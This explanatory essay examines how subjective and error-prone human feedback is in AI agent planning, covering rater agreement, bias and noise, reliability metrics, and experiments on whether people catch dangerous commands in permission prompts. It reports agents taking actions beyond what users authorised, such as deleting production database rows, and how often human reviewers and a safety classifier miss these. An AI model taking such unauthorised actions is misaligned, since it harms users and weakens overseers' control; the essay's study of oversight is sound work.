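# Human feedback in agent planning: how subjective it is, and what that does to reliability

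## What is human feedback in agent planning, and where does it enter?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over several steps. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on text, which can write a plan in ordinary words and issue commands to other software. These agents book travel, fill in web forms, edit code and update databases. Few work entirely alone. During a task, a person may comment on the plan, correct a step, approve a payment or send back a result, and the agent changes course. This is in-loop feedback, and the person who gives it is a human critic.

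Human critics disagree with one another, and the same critic may judge the same step differently on another day. All of them sometimes miss mistakes. An agent that acts on their judgements takes on some of that variation, which matters most where people rely on the agent to do a job correctly every time.

### The planning loop

An agent that plans with feedback repeats five operations until the task ends. Let g be the request as the person typed it, and w what the person actually wants, which the request rarely captures in full. In round t:

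- The agent writes or revises a plan from the request and the history so far: pₜ = Plan(g, hₜ).
- It takes the next action in that plan: aₜ = Act(pₜ, hₜ).
- The environment returns an observation, such as a search result or an error message: oₜ = Env(aₜ).
- A human critic may comment, judging by w: fₜ = Critic(w, pₜ, aₜ, oₜ). Often fₜ is empty.
- All of this joins the history, from which the next plan follows: hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + (pₜ, aₜ, oₜ, fₜ).

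A trajectory is the complete history of one run. The order varies more in real systems, where a person can comment on a plan before the agent has done anything, or hold back an action until they have read it. In the basic form, nothing checks whether fₜ is correct. The agent adds the comment to the history alongside the observations and bases its next plan on it, whether the comment was right or wrong.

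*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks for agents, includes a case that illustrates the loop, in which a passenger asks to change a flight. The obvious plan is to find the reservation, look up other flights and make the change. But the first lookup shows a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules do not allow to be changed. The agent has to drop that plan and offer another: cancel the ticket and book a new one. Suppose the passenger agrees but adds that she will not fly before nine in the morning. The agent searches again, proposes a 10:40 departure, waits for her approval, then cancels and rebooks. The ticket class and her remark about mornings both changed the plan, but the agent could look up only the ticket class.

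### Feedback from the environment, from models and from people

*A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which counts work in the field up to August 2023, sorts feedback by whether it comes from the environment, a model or people. Environmental feedback is the result of an action, such as a completion signal in a game, an execution error or a page of search results. Model feedback is criticism of the agent's work by a language model, which may be the same model that did the work. *A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents* (Liu, Bai and colleagues) also puts feedback from people in its own group, but it divides the rest into feedback that an agent generates for itself, feedback from external tools such as compilers and search engines, and feedback that agents give each other.

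There is good reason to distinguish a user's replies from database results. In τ-bench, the same database command on the same data always returns the same answer. Yao and colleagues model the user's replies as random draws because the same message from the agent can get different replies.

Wang and colleagues write that human feedback "is a subjective signal". They say it can bring the agent into line with human values and preferences, and can reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods. These two benefits require different things of the person giving feedback. The passenger is the authority on whether she minds early flights, but to catch an invented flight number she has to know the timetable or check it, and she can get that wrong.

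The survey's example is Inner Monologue, a 2022 system in which a language model planned for a robot and could ask a person to describe the scene. It added the answer to its prompt and continued planning. This feedback is a matter of fact rather than taste, since a question about what is on the table has a right answer. The feedback was similarly factual in *Voyager* (2023), an agent that played Minecraft by writing code. Its version of GPT-4 could not process images, so people looked at the houses and portals it built and told it what was out of place, and it revised its code from the previous round. Both systems are now dated, and in both the person mainly described what the model could not see. Huq, Bigham and colleagues (2026) write in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* that people are now involved to shape preferences and to correct the agent's behaviour as the task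 unfolds. Shaping preferences leaves far more room for people to differ.

Feedback also differs in how much it tells the agent. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, distinguish four types:

- Evaluative feedback is a verdict, such as a thumbs-down on an itinerary. It costs the person almost nothing and gives the agent little idea of what to change.
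- Corrective feedback is a direct edit, such as replacing the chosen flight with another. It is precise, and it takes more effort.
- Guidance is an instruction, demonstration or critique ("direct flights only"). It works only as well as the person can put the wish into words.
- Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the agent infers a wish, for instance that the passenger scrolls past every flight with a stopover. It needs no extra effort and is easy to misread.

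### Where a person can step in

| Point of entry | In the flight example |
|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | The passenger caps the fare and rules out one airline |
| Editing the plan | She adds a step: check the cancellation fee first |
| Answering a question | The agent asks which of two airports she means |
| Correcting a step | She points out that the search covers the wrong month |
| Approving an action | She confirms the cancellation before it goes through |
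| Taking over | She types in the payment details herself |
| Checking the result | She reads the new itinerary |

The first and last rows are borderline cases under the definition. A fare cap is not a response to anything the agent has done, and a final check counts as in-loop feedback only if the agent can still redo the work.

How people use these openings for feedback is less well documented than how designers intend them to be used. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), the most detailed study so far, draws on interviews with 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Almost all used coding agents several times a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. The study therefore describes well-equipped, experienced users and should not be generalized to everyone.

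Some of these developers put a lot of work into limiting what the agent could do. One kept a list of things it must never delete, and another maintained a file of standing instructions and called it "the most important asset". Others left the default settings alone. Several felt they had little control over what the agent did in any case.

Developers gave more of their attention to planning together with the agent. They drafted designs with it, questioned its choices, cut the job into small pieces and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves, because fixing a design takes less work than repairing finished code. Their main problem was the gap between g and w. One developer gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent builds exactly that route, whereas a good programmer would have made the length of the break adjustable. Some designers now build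 this planning stage into the product. *Magentic-UI* (2025) shows the plan as an editable list of steps before the agent acts. Its designers hypothesize several benefits, including that people can add what they already know about the task, that they may plan better than the agent in some fields, and that a visible plan is easier to supervise.

The developers did little while the agent was running. Most did not set out to read its reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at it skimmed. They noticed trouble through rough cues such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent partway through often failed. One developer found that it did not recover even when given the right information, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that close watching was unnecessary because the tasks were small. If so, developers might behave quite differently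 on longer tasks.

Review after the run was the work that developers discussed most, and here they differed widely. One read and approved every line. Another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did;
- taking passing tests as proof that the code is correct;
- skimming summaries and outputs for anything odd;
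- trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground.

The last of these is the most worrying, because the developer relies on the agent where they are least able to check its work. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading lines that "looked legit". The agent cannot distinguish this kind of approval from one given after an hour of careful reading.

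People also vary in whether they say anything at all. In 400 real web-browsing runs, with over 4,200 human and agent actions, Huq and colleagues found four patterns: hands-off supervision, hands-on oversight, joint work on the task, and full takeover by the user. Experience shifts the pattern. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including those with its coding agent Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve more actions automatically and yet interrupt more often, and the agent pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. An empty fₜ is therefore hard to interpret: the person may have agreed with the step or may never have seen it. (How well approval prompts work is a separate matter, and researchers have measured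 it.)

### In-loop feedback and training data

Human judgement first enters most agents during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Zou and colleagues class such rankings as evaluative feedback, together with ratings and right-or-wrong verdicts, but people give these rankings under very different conditions from those of a running task. A training set pools a great many comparisons, so one stray click hardly changes the result, and developers can inspect the data and drop careless raters before using it. In-loop feedback usually comes from one person with little time, and it takes effect at once without being averaged with other feedback. If the passenger approves the wrong flight, the agent buys it.

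A little arithmetic shows what the missing average costs. Suppose people score a proposed step on a numerical scale, and v is the score that would best serve the goal. Each person's score is v + b + e, where b is an error that everyone shares and e is individual scatter with mean zero and variance s². Then:

- expected squared error of one judge = b² + s²
- expected squared error of the average of n independent judges = b² + s²/n

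Suppose human judges share a bias of b = 1, and each judge's score also varies independently with a standard deviation of s = 2. One judge then has an expected squared error of 5, while the average of 25 judges has an expected squared error of 1.16. Averaging removes most of the noise but none of the bias, so an agent with a single human critic is exposed to both in full.

### Disagreement and error

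The arithmetic assumes that a single right score v exists, but many steps don't have one. One passenger rejects a 6 a.m. departure because she hates early starts, and another accepts it because it is cheap. This is a preference difference, because they want different things (different w) and neither is mistaken. Averaging their wishes would put both of them on a midday flight that suits neither. A judgement error is feedback that goes against the person's own goal. For example, a passenger approves a flight to the wrong one of a city's two airports because she did not read the airport code. She would have refused the flight if she had noticed.

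When one person approves a plan and another rejects it, they may want different things, or one of them may have made an error of judgement. Telling which takes more information, such as what each person wanted, or what they say once they are shown a detail they missed. Judgement errors can be noisy, as when a tired reviewer approves a plan on Friday that they would have rejected on Monday. They can also be biased, as when a whole team approves any plan that reads fluently.

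The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own overall rate of yes and no but assigned the answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. The correction matters a lot for agents because reviewers approve most steps. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90 of 100 steps and give the same verdict on 88. Chance alone would give an agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Each reviewer rejected ten steps, but only four steps were rejected by both.

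Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, not correctness. Two reviewers who share a bias can have a kappa of 1 and both be wrong, and a kappa near 0 can come from different tastes rather than errors.

### Reliability

Reliability here means how consistently an agent succeeds when the same task is repeated. Agents with the same average success rate can differ in reliability. For example, two agents might both succeed in half of their runs, but one always completes the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they can't predict whether the second will succeed on any given task.

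Yao and colleagues measure the difference with pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For eight attempts in a row, the first agent above has a pass^8 of 50% and the second one of about 0.4%. Even a 90% chance on each attempt gives only 43% for eight successes in a row. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, it completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Those scores are out of date, but the gap between single and repeated success has not gone away. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and found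 that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They use the word more broadly, to take in robustness, predictability and the severity of failures. Their score for consistent outcomes also differs from pass^k in one respect: an agent that fails a task every time gets full marks for consistency.

Neither measure was designed for a human critic whose answers may change. In τ-bench, a language model plays the user from a written brief, and Yao and colleagues revised each brief until only one final result was possible. They note that if a brief does not name a preferred payment method, the simulated user may choose differently from run to run, and the booking records will differ even though the agent has done nothing wrong. Fixing the result this way is sensible for testing an agent by itself, but a real passenger's changing answers are one more reason why the same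 request can end in different bookings.

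## Why do people judge the same step differently, and by how much?

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm work with Magentic-UI, the web agent that shows its plan as an editable list. They were familiar with such agents but had not used this one. Each had an hour to run three set tasks side by side and then one of their own, while thinking aloud. One set task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two small children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets if they went four times in a year.

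The sum has more than one reasonable answer because the aquarium charges different prices on different days. The three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation. One would have used the average price, one the highest price, and one only the weekend prices. A family that can only go on Saturdays should ignore the Tuesday price, and a family on a tight budget may want to know the most it could pay.

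This was an early study of a few people from one firm, meant to find problems for later designs to solve, so its counts are rough. Its value is in the reasons people gave while they worked, which their verdicts alone would not have shown.

### What people want

The aquarium request didn't say which days the family would visit or where they lived. The agent assumed they lived outside Washington state. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both then wanted resident prices, which the agent failed to provide.

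An unstated goal can cause both preference differences and judgement errors. Critics who notice that the goal is missing make assumptions based on their own circumstances, so their preferences differ. A Seattle resident who doesn't notice and accepts the out-of-state figure has made a judgement error.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* when they wrote rules for labelling recorded web tasks as successes or failures. In one example, a user asks where NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, is taking place, and the agent leaves out the second venue in Mexico City. In another, a user asks for a table through the booking site Resy, and the agent books one through OpenTable. Some users would be satisfied with these results and others would not. The researchers decided to judge such cases by the main intent, forgiving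 small deviations such as rounding $5.95 to $6 but not extras that the user never asked for, such as a product warranty. Rules like these make labels more consistent, but an agent can't learn from them what its own user wants.

An agent can often get missing information by asking. One participant in the aquarium study, who wanted restaurant recommendations, said the agent should have asked about their budget and whether they were vegan. People's answers will still differ because they value different things. Seven of the twelve participants added their own preferences to the plan at the planning stage. These differences do no harm while the agent works for one person, but on a shared task, such as a trip for a whole team, the agent needs to know whose answer counts.

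People who want the same result can also differ over how much of it is enough. Another assigned task was to find all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site and save them in an alphabetical list. One participant got five of the six recipes, noticed that one was missing, and called the result "probably good enough", although it failed the task as worded. Three of the twelve participants accepted small inaccuracies like this. Knowingly accepting an incomplete list is a preference about how to spend one's time, whereas believing the list is complete is an error.

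People also change what they want during a task, because the work reveals options they had not thought of. Five participants expanded their goal after seeing results, for instance by ordering more dishes once they had seen the menu. Three changed the output format they had asked for. When a restaurant's website caused problems, one participant asked for a table comparing several vendors instead. Some of these changes came after the agent had delivered its final answer, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to score those attempts separately against the old and new goals.

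In the planning loop, where fₜ = Critic(w, pₜ, aₜ, oₜ), the critic judges by a fixed wish w. Writing wₜ would be more accurate, because the wish can change in every round. A passenger who approves a plan at step 2 and objects to it at step 20 may be right both times, since she knows more at step 20. An agent that treats her earlier approval as settled would mistake this difference in preference for inconsistency.

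### What people know and see

Other disagreements come from differences in what people know, not what they want. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked annotators, people who label recorded runs, to judge whether each step's subgoal was feasible. For example, an agent may need an option that sits in an unopened submenu. An annotator who knows the program calls the subgoal feasible, while one who doesn't may reasonably conclude that the option does not exist. The option does exist, so the second annotator has made a judgement error. *OSWorld-Pro* assigned tasks that involved code to technically skilled annotators, but a user working alone, like the developer who approved code in a language they barely knew, has no such person to ask.

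Expertise doesn't resolve every disagreement, though. In one of the paper's examples, a step adds a new function to a program but also introduces a bug. An annotator can reasonably count that as progress or not, depending on whether they focus on the function or the bug.

People also see different parts of what the agent did. The remaining set task in the aquarium study was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant read the log and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. A second critic looking at the browser would have rejected what the first one accepted, without wanting anything different. In the aquarium task, the agent estimated the youth price in six of the twelve attempts because it could not find the real one, and only three of those six participants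 noticed. Ten of the twelve aquarium answers were wrong in the end, even though the researchers accepted any default choice that the participant had not ruled out. (The same team later tested other ways of displaying a run.)

People's judgments of a step also depend on when they look. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 619 failed runs of six computer-use agents back to the step that caused the failure. In 602 of them, the error became plain before the recording ended, with a median delay of 17 steps. In 60% of those 602, the evidence first appeared at the last step. Two careful critics may therefore give opposite verdicts on the same work if one checks just after the bad step and the other checks at the end of the run.

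Rosset and colleagues give a rough idea of how often people's verdicts rest on something they missed. They had outside annotators judge 106 recorded web runs, then showed them an automated verifier's verdict and reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. One annotator described a house-cleaning task in which the agent had filtered for weekly cleaning on one site, so that requirement looked satisfied. But the agent finally recommended a cleaner from a different source, and nothing confirmed that this cleaner offered weekly visits.

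When an annotator changes a verdict after seeing a missed detail, that is good evidence that the first verdict was an error. The 16.6% figure could be too high, because some annotators may have deferred to the model, or too low, because the verifier may also have missed details. The direction of the changes is more informative than the exact rate. If most of the changes were real corrections, the annotators' first verdicts were biased towards approval.

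### Mood, order and fatigue

A person may also judge the same step differently at different times, even with no new information. A tired reviewer skims, and a mediocre plan looks better after two terrible ones. Interruptions matter too. One participant in the aquarium study, who was managing several runs at once, said it was hard to go back to a run if they didn't check it immediately.

Such effects are hard to spot in a single verdict, because the person can usually give a reason for it, but they show up across many similar decisions. *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (Linder et al., 2014) examined more than 21,000 primary care visits for acute respiratory infections, many of which do not call for antibiotics. The odds that a clinician prescribed them were about a quarter higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first. Prescribing is the easy option, since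 refusing means explaining the refusal to a patient who expected a prescription. Approving is likewise the easy option for someone whose agent keeps asking for permission. The size of the effect may be quite different for agent users, but the mechanism would be the same.

This kind of variation is nearly always judgement error, since neither the plan nor what the person wants has changed. There are exceptions, such as when someone orders dinner while hungry and may really want something different.

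### Separating bias from noise

The earlier arithmetic split a judge's expected squared error into a part that everyone shares, b², and individual scatter, s². Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), take the scatter apart further:

- mean squared error = bias² + noise²
- noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise is the variation in reviewers' average scores: some are lenient and others harsh. Pattern noise is what remains of a reviewer's stable reactions to particular cases after allowing for how harsh they are overall. One reviewer may be severe about tight connections and relaxed about price. Occasion noise is the variation in one reviewer's scores for the same case at different times. (The book also uses "pattern noise" in a wider sense that includes occasion noise. Here the two are separate.)

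Suppose three reviewers score an agent's travel plans from 0 to 10 against their company's written travel policy, so each plan has a correct score. They approve any plan that scores 6 or more. Each reviewer scores the same two plans in March and again in April, having forgotten the first scores.

| Plan | Right score | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9, then 7 | 7, then 9 | 6, then 4 |
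| B | 4 | 7, then 9 | 3, then 1 | 4, then 6 |

The components are:

- Bias: the scores for plan A average 7 and those for plan B average 5, each 1 above the right score. Bias² is 1.
- Level noise: Ana averages 8, Ben 5 and Carla 5, against an overall average of 6. Level noise² is (2² + 1² + 1²) / 3 = 2.
- Pattern noise: Ben is 1 point harsher than average, so one would expect him to give plan A a 6 and plan B a 4. He averages 8 and 2, which is 2 points off each time. Ana and Carla are each 1 point off their expected scores. Pattern noise² is (2² + 1² + 1²) / 3 = 2.
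- Occasion noise: every score is 1 point away from that reviewer's own average for that plan. Occasion noise² is 1.

The total is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6, which matches the average of the twelve squared errors. Ben and Carla are equally harsh on average, but Ben sees a large difference between the plans, while Carla's average difference is zero. She approves the good plan and rejects the bad one in March, then does the reverse in April.

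How much of this noise reaches an agent depends on who reviews its plans. If Ana reviews them all, her leniency and habits stay the same, and only occasion noise makes her scores vary between runs. Her feedback is predictable even when it is wrong, as when she approves plan B in both months. If each plan goes to whichever reviewer is free, level and pattern noise also make the scores vary, and the average variance in a plan's score rises from 1 to 5. An agent would tend to repeat the same mistakes under Ana, but would be much harder to predict under a rota.

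Like the earlier arithmetic, the decomposition assumes that a right score exists. If Ben is the one travelling and marks plan B down because he hates stopovers, calling that pattern noise would treat a preference as an error. Leniency can also be a considered view of what is good enough. Still, measuring noise takes only several judgements of the same case, while bias is harder to measure because it requires knowing the right answer.

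### How far people agree about agent runs

Most of the agreement figures here come from researchers building tests for agents, who needed dependable labels for recorded runs. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had nine graduate students judge 931 runs of phone agents as successes or failures, with two to four students on each run. On average, two students agreed 88.4% of the time. After they talked through their disagreements, 52.8% of the runs counted as successes. At that rate, chance agreement is 0.528² + 0.472² ≈ 0.50, so kappa is roughly (0.884 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.77. This figure is approximate because each student's own success rate may have differed from the final one.

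Hu and colleagues had a second annotator label 30% of the runs of three desktop agents. They report kappas of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.86 for agreement on whether the agent completed the whole task. The first two may not measure agreement between people at all, because they match, to rounding, the paper's results for agreement between people and a model judge, and the paper does not explain why. The third is for an agent called OpenCUA-72B. Raw agreement for that agent was 98.6%, but much of that would be expected by chance because the agent nearly always failed.

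Rosset and colleagues asked annotators two separate questions about each run. The outcome question was whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and the process question was how well the agent had worked, given the obstacles it met. If an agent does everything right but then reaches a login page and has no password, it passes on process and fails on outcome. *OSWorld-Pro* asked about single steps and compared each annotator's labels with those of a reviewer who had not yet seen the annotator's labels.

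| Study | Question | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | Did the phone agent succeed? | about 0.77 |
| Hu and colleagues | Did OpenCUA-72B complete the whole task? | 0.86 |
| Rosset and colleagues | Would a reasonable user consider the task done? | 0.57 |
| | Did the agent work well? (yes or no) | 0.45 |
| | Did the agent work well? (rubric score of at least 0.8 out of 1) | 0.36 |
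| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Which subgoal did this step aim at? | 0.99 |
| | Did the step complete the subgoal? | 0.94 |
| | Did the step make progress? | 0.87 |
| | Was the subgoal possible? | 0.85 |

The annotators in Rosset's study disagreed about the process in 29 of the 106 runs and about the outcome in 22, a modest gap. The lowest kappa, 0.36, overstates how far apart they were. Their rubric scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.21 on average and correlated at 0.62. A cut-off at 0.8 turns a small difference, such as 0.75 versus 0.85, into opposite verdicts, and an approval button can do the same to a small difference of opinion between critics.

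*OSWorld-Pro* has the same order for completion and progress, but its highest kappa is for a question about process, which subgoal a step aimed at. People evidently find it easy to say what a step was for, but they differ more over whether it helped or could have worked.

The two studies differ in more than the questions they asked. Rosset's annotators had ten practice runs and then judged tasks on websites, where a request can mean several things. OSWorld-Pro recruited people with at least six months' experience of this work, tested them, and split each task into about nine small subgoals. Its contractor also threw out tasks with unclear goals before labelling began, which removes a good deal of disagreement before it can be measured. Its annotators then spent 5 to 20 hours on each task.

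These figures are hard to apply to in-loop feedback, mainly because the annotators worked under different conditions. They all judged recordings, with guidance on what to look for and time to look, and their judgements did not change what the agent did. A person at an approval prompt may have a few seconds, no rubric and an unfinished run, which should make their judgements less consistent. However, users know what they want, while annotators have to guess what a reasonable user would want. The kappas measure how well people agree under conditions designed to help them agree, and do not measure how consistent a busy user would be.

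Agreement within one team is also a poor guide to agreement between teams. AgentRewardBench, an earlier collection of web runs with expert labels, had 89.3% agreement on success in the subset where its makers measured it. An expert on Rosset's team rechecked 30 of the runs that those annotators had passed, and failed 8 of them under the team's own rules. In one of the 8, the agent was asked to find the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, and it chose one with a phone screenshot. This was one person's second opinion on a small sample, but it fits the pattern that level noise between teams would produce, in which each team is fairly consistent and one is harsher.

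Agreement drops when people have to say why a run went wrong. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains simulated runs, about half of which end in something unsafe. Each unsafe run has three labels: where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong, and what harm followed. Three graduate students independently labelled 50 of the unsafe runs. They matched the benchmark's final label 84.7% of the time on the source of the risk, 84.7% on the harm, and 67.3% on what the agent did wrong.

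These are raw percentages, and they compare each student with a reference answer instead of with another student, so they can't go in the table of kappas. Part of the drop comes from the number of options, which is 14 for what the agent did wrong, 8 for the source and 10 for the harm. If all the options were equally common, chance alone would match 7% of the labels for what the agent did wrong. A rough correction for chance gives about 0.65 for that label and about 0.83 for each of the other two, so most of the drop remains.

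The disagreement seems to come from the categories, since several can fit one run and annotators may choose only one. In one run, an agent sets a patient's COVID-19 status to positive although the result is unverified and another record shows a negative test. *ATBench* labels this a procedural deviation, but someone else could fairly call it an unconfirmed action, which is also on the list. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop in a small test. Two people sorted 20 sentences about agents' behaviour, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.87 with broad categories and 0.72 with finer ones.

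The reviewers who checked all of *ATBench* before its release saw the same pattern. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only 5 of 1,000 runs, but revised at least one of the finer labels on 129 of the 497 unsafe runs. The original labels came from the software that generated the runs, so these corrections show how hard the labels are to get right but don't directly measure agreement between people.

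A human critic who objects to a step usually says both that it is wrong and why. If in-loop critics resemble these annotators, their judgment that a step is wrong is more reliable than their explanation. An agent needs the explanation to decide what to change, so it may correctly stop at a faulty step but then make the wrong change.

### The same person twice

A kappa between two people doesn't separate level, pattern and occasion noise. To isolate occasion noise, researchers need a test-retest study, in which the same person judges the same item twice, with the same information and enough time in between to forget the first verdict. The 16.6% of verdicts that changed in Rosset's study don't isolate it, because the annotators had read an argument before judging again.

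Estimating software effort is close to reviewing an agent's plan, since both involve reading a description of software work and forming a view of it. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen (2007) asked seven experienced professionals to estimate the effort for 60 development tasks over three months. Six of the tasks came up twice. When the same person estimated the same task again, the two estimates differed by 71% on average, and the correlation between them was 0.7. The 71% does not carry over to approvals, because the study was small and estimating hours is harder than deciding whether a plan is acceptable.

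Inconsistency within people also limits how far they can agree with each other. Let a judge's score be t + e, where t is their settled view of a case and e is the effect of the occasion, independent each time. The correlation between the judge's own two scores is:

r = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

Suppose two judges hold exactly the same settled views and are equally changeable. The correlation between their scores is also r, because they share t and each has a separate e. If r is 0.7, they will seem to disagree on quite a few cases even though they hold the same opinions. Some of the disagreement between annotators that looks like a difference in taste or standards may therefore come from each annotator's own inconsistency.

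Asking the same person again reduces only occasion noise. If Carla scored every plan twice and the company used the average, her occasion noise² would fall from 1 to 0.5, but her level and pattern noise would not change. In the example, both plans would get a 5, and she would reject them both, including the one that deserved approval.

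## How often do people notice a wrong step?

Critics can agree closely with each other and still miss many errors. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous steps that a critic notices and stops. To measure it, researchers need steps that they already know are wrong. The simplest way to get them is to plant a harmful command or a hidden bug in an agent's work. The researchers then record who objects. Letting a planted step through is a judgement error if nobody could want its result.

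### Dangerous commands

In its manual mode, the coding agent Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most of these prompts by default on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) includes an experiment on how well people had been checking commands.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it never ran anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

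Anthropic ran the same commands past its classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The rest of the table follows from these counts:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
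|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have been a useful second check if their few refusals had fallen on commands that the classifier missed. In fact they stopped 5% of those commands, compared with 15% of the ones the classifier blocked. Some commands were presumably harder for both to recognise. (Whether a classifier should take the person's place is a larger question.)

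With so many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. The test setting is a bigger source of uncertainty. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do any damage. A developer whose own database is at stake might read more closely. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and real harmful commands can look far more routine than a "clearly dangerous" one. The 13.6% figure is reliable for these testers and commands, but much less so for developers in general, because it is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

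Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product, and it did not report false-alarm rates for either side of this comparison. This matters because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives rates for both false alarms and misses. The version of the classifier described there wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic also concedes in the post that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

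In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on his weblog, Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not do it safely. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier, and he asks for more independent confirmation of the announcement's other security claims.

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with sessions under the classifier, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the classifier, there was a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting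 rows from a production database.

This comparison is observational, so it can't show that the classifier caused the difference. Users chose which mode to use, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and anyone who follows that advice adds dangerous work to the manual group. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged more trivial incidents in one mode, that mode would look safer than it was. The real sessions show the same pattern as the experiment, but they are much weaker evidence.

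### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier post put the figure at 93%. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many people click without reading. That may well be true, but the rate alone doesn't prove it, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. One reviewer reads every request and refuses 9 of the 10 harmful ones, along with 21 harmless ones out of caution. Another reads nothing and refuses 30 requests at random. Both approve 97% of the requests, but the first catches 90% of the harmful ones, while the second catches about 3% on average.

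Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, c the catch rate, and f the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. Then:

approval rate = 1 − [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

A 97% approval rate means reviewers refused 3% of requests. If 1% of requests were harmful, reviewers could have caught all of them, none, or any share in between. If 10% were harmful, reviewers caught at most 30% of them. Some harmful requests must have got through if more than 3% of requests were harmful, but Anthropic doesn't publish that share. At 3% or below, the approval rate can't show whether any got through. The swapped command is better evidence of inattention because every tester who approved it was wrong.

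Approval rates also leave out steps people no longer review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. This is plausible, because a plan is usually easier to read than a shell command and arrives while the person is thinking about the whole job rather than doing something else.

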